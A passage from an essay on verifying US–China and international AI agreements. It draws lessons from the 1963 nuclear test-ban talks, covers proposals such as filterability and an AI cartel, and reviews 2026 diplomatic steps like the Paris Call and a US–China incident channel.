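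Daley thinks the problem gets worse as AI improves, because better software might work out from records of chip use how often a lab runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing. The inspected state therefore hands over less data. That leaves more doubt, so the other state asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. He proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*, under which a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

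Some measures would reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors could visit without seeing it. They also suggest that states could delay checks until the information was less sensitive, although a long delay would remove the warning that Daley wants.

Protecting a model's weights against theft may even help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watching that data centre closely. If the weights can't leave, inspectors don't have to look for copies elsewhere. A holder can guard its weights and still accept inspection, but hiding or burying the whole site makes inspection harder.

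### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording.

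Daley says each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a scientific calculation. If there had been 50 doubtful tremors a year, three random inspections would have covered 6 per cent of them and seven would have covered 14 per cent. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds of inspecting a secret test would have been better. Even so, it is hard to see why a government should feel safe with seven inspections but not with three.

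The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries then carried out hundreds of them. An AI agreement might similarly cover the large data centres that satellites can see and leave out smaller ones.

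Opponents of a full ban also stressed a real technical problem: a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be hard to do and that the state might be caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where someone can always describe another way to hide a training run and conclude that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

Such objections are not always sincere. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in a 1985 book that worries about verification may reflect a real wish for a lasting agreement or may be a convenient way to avoid one. The same is probably true of AI, because a government that expects to win the race has an incentive to set a standard of proof that nobody can meet.

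Daley recommends that American and Chinese scientists test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators used its work in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But the group's work took two decades, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### The dead zone and the cartel

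Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, are more pessimistic about AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see code and internal systems to tell them apart. AI is also part of so many civilian and military activities that this access would reveal far more than the agreement covers. Nuclear technology differs on both counts. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or financial system, which is one reason states accepted IAEA inspections. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

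One proposal is to make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. A small group of leading states and companies, called an AI cartel, would agree that AI in weapons must carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware or networks, or keep records of its reasoning that people can read. Members would audit one another's military systems and refuse military AI to countries that didn't follow the rules, much as countries that export nuclear technology demand safeguards from their customers. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets.

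A state that wanted to hide a military system could leave off the mark, and other states would still have to search for it. The cartel also does little to ease the fear that an unmarked civilian model will turn out to be decisive, which is what motivates a preventive attack. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if a secret advantage would neither last long nor gain a state very much. Daley makes a similar assumption about monitoring, since a leading state that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. Both schemes would therefore be weakest when a state could gain a large or lasting advantage, which is the situation rivals fear most.

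The dead zone seems to describe rules about what AI is used for better than rules about how much computing anyone may use. If a limit on training runs applies to everyone, inspectors don't have to decide whether a model will design drugs or missiles. But they would still be working inside buildings full of secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe's second problem would remain. Harack and colleagues similarly think states could eventually verify rules for data centres, but they expect only limited success with AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

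### What governments have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China allows either to inspect the other's AI. Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing in May 2026 and met again in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

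The agreement between the United States and China, like the one in 1963, covered only what needed no inspectors, and Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and saw no reason to open up its AI while it was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, although tests earlier in 2026 suggested about eight months.

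In November Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), as did ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the call is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It may still be useful as practice, because companies used to outside testers will find it easier to accept foreign ones.

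Al Jazeera reported later that month that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Nuclear arms control is not an encouraging precedent. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

A framework agreed by the end of 2027 could include chip counts, protection for whistle-blowers and a right to request urgent inspections, because none of these needs new technology. Reliable checks on training runs would probably have to come later, perhaps too late if Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is right.
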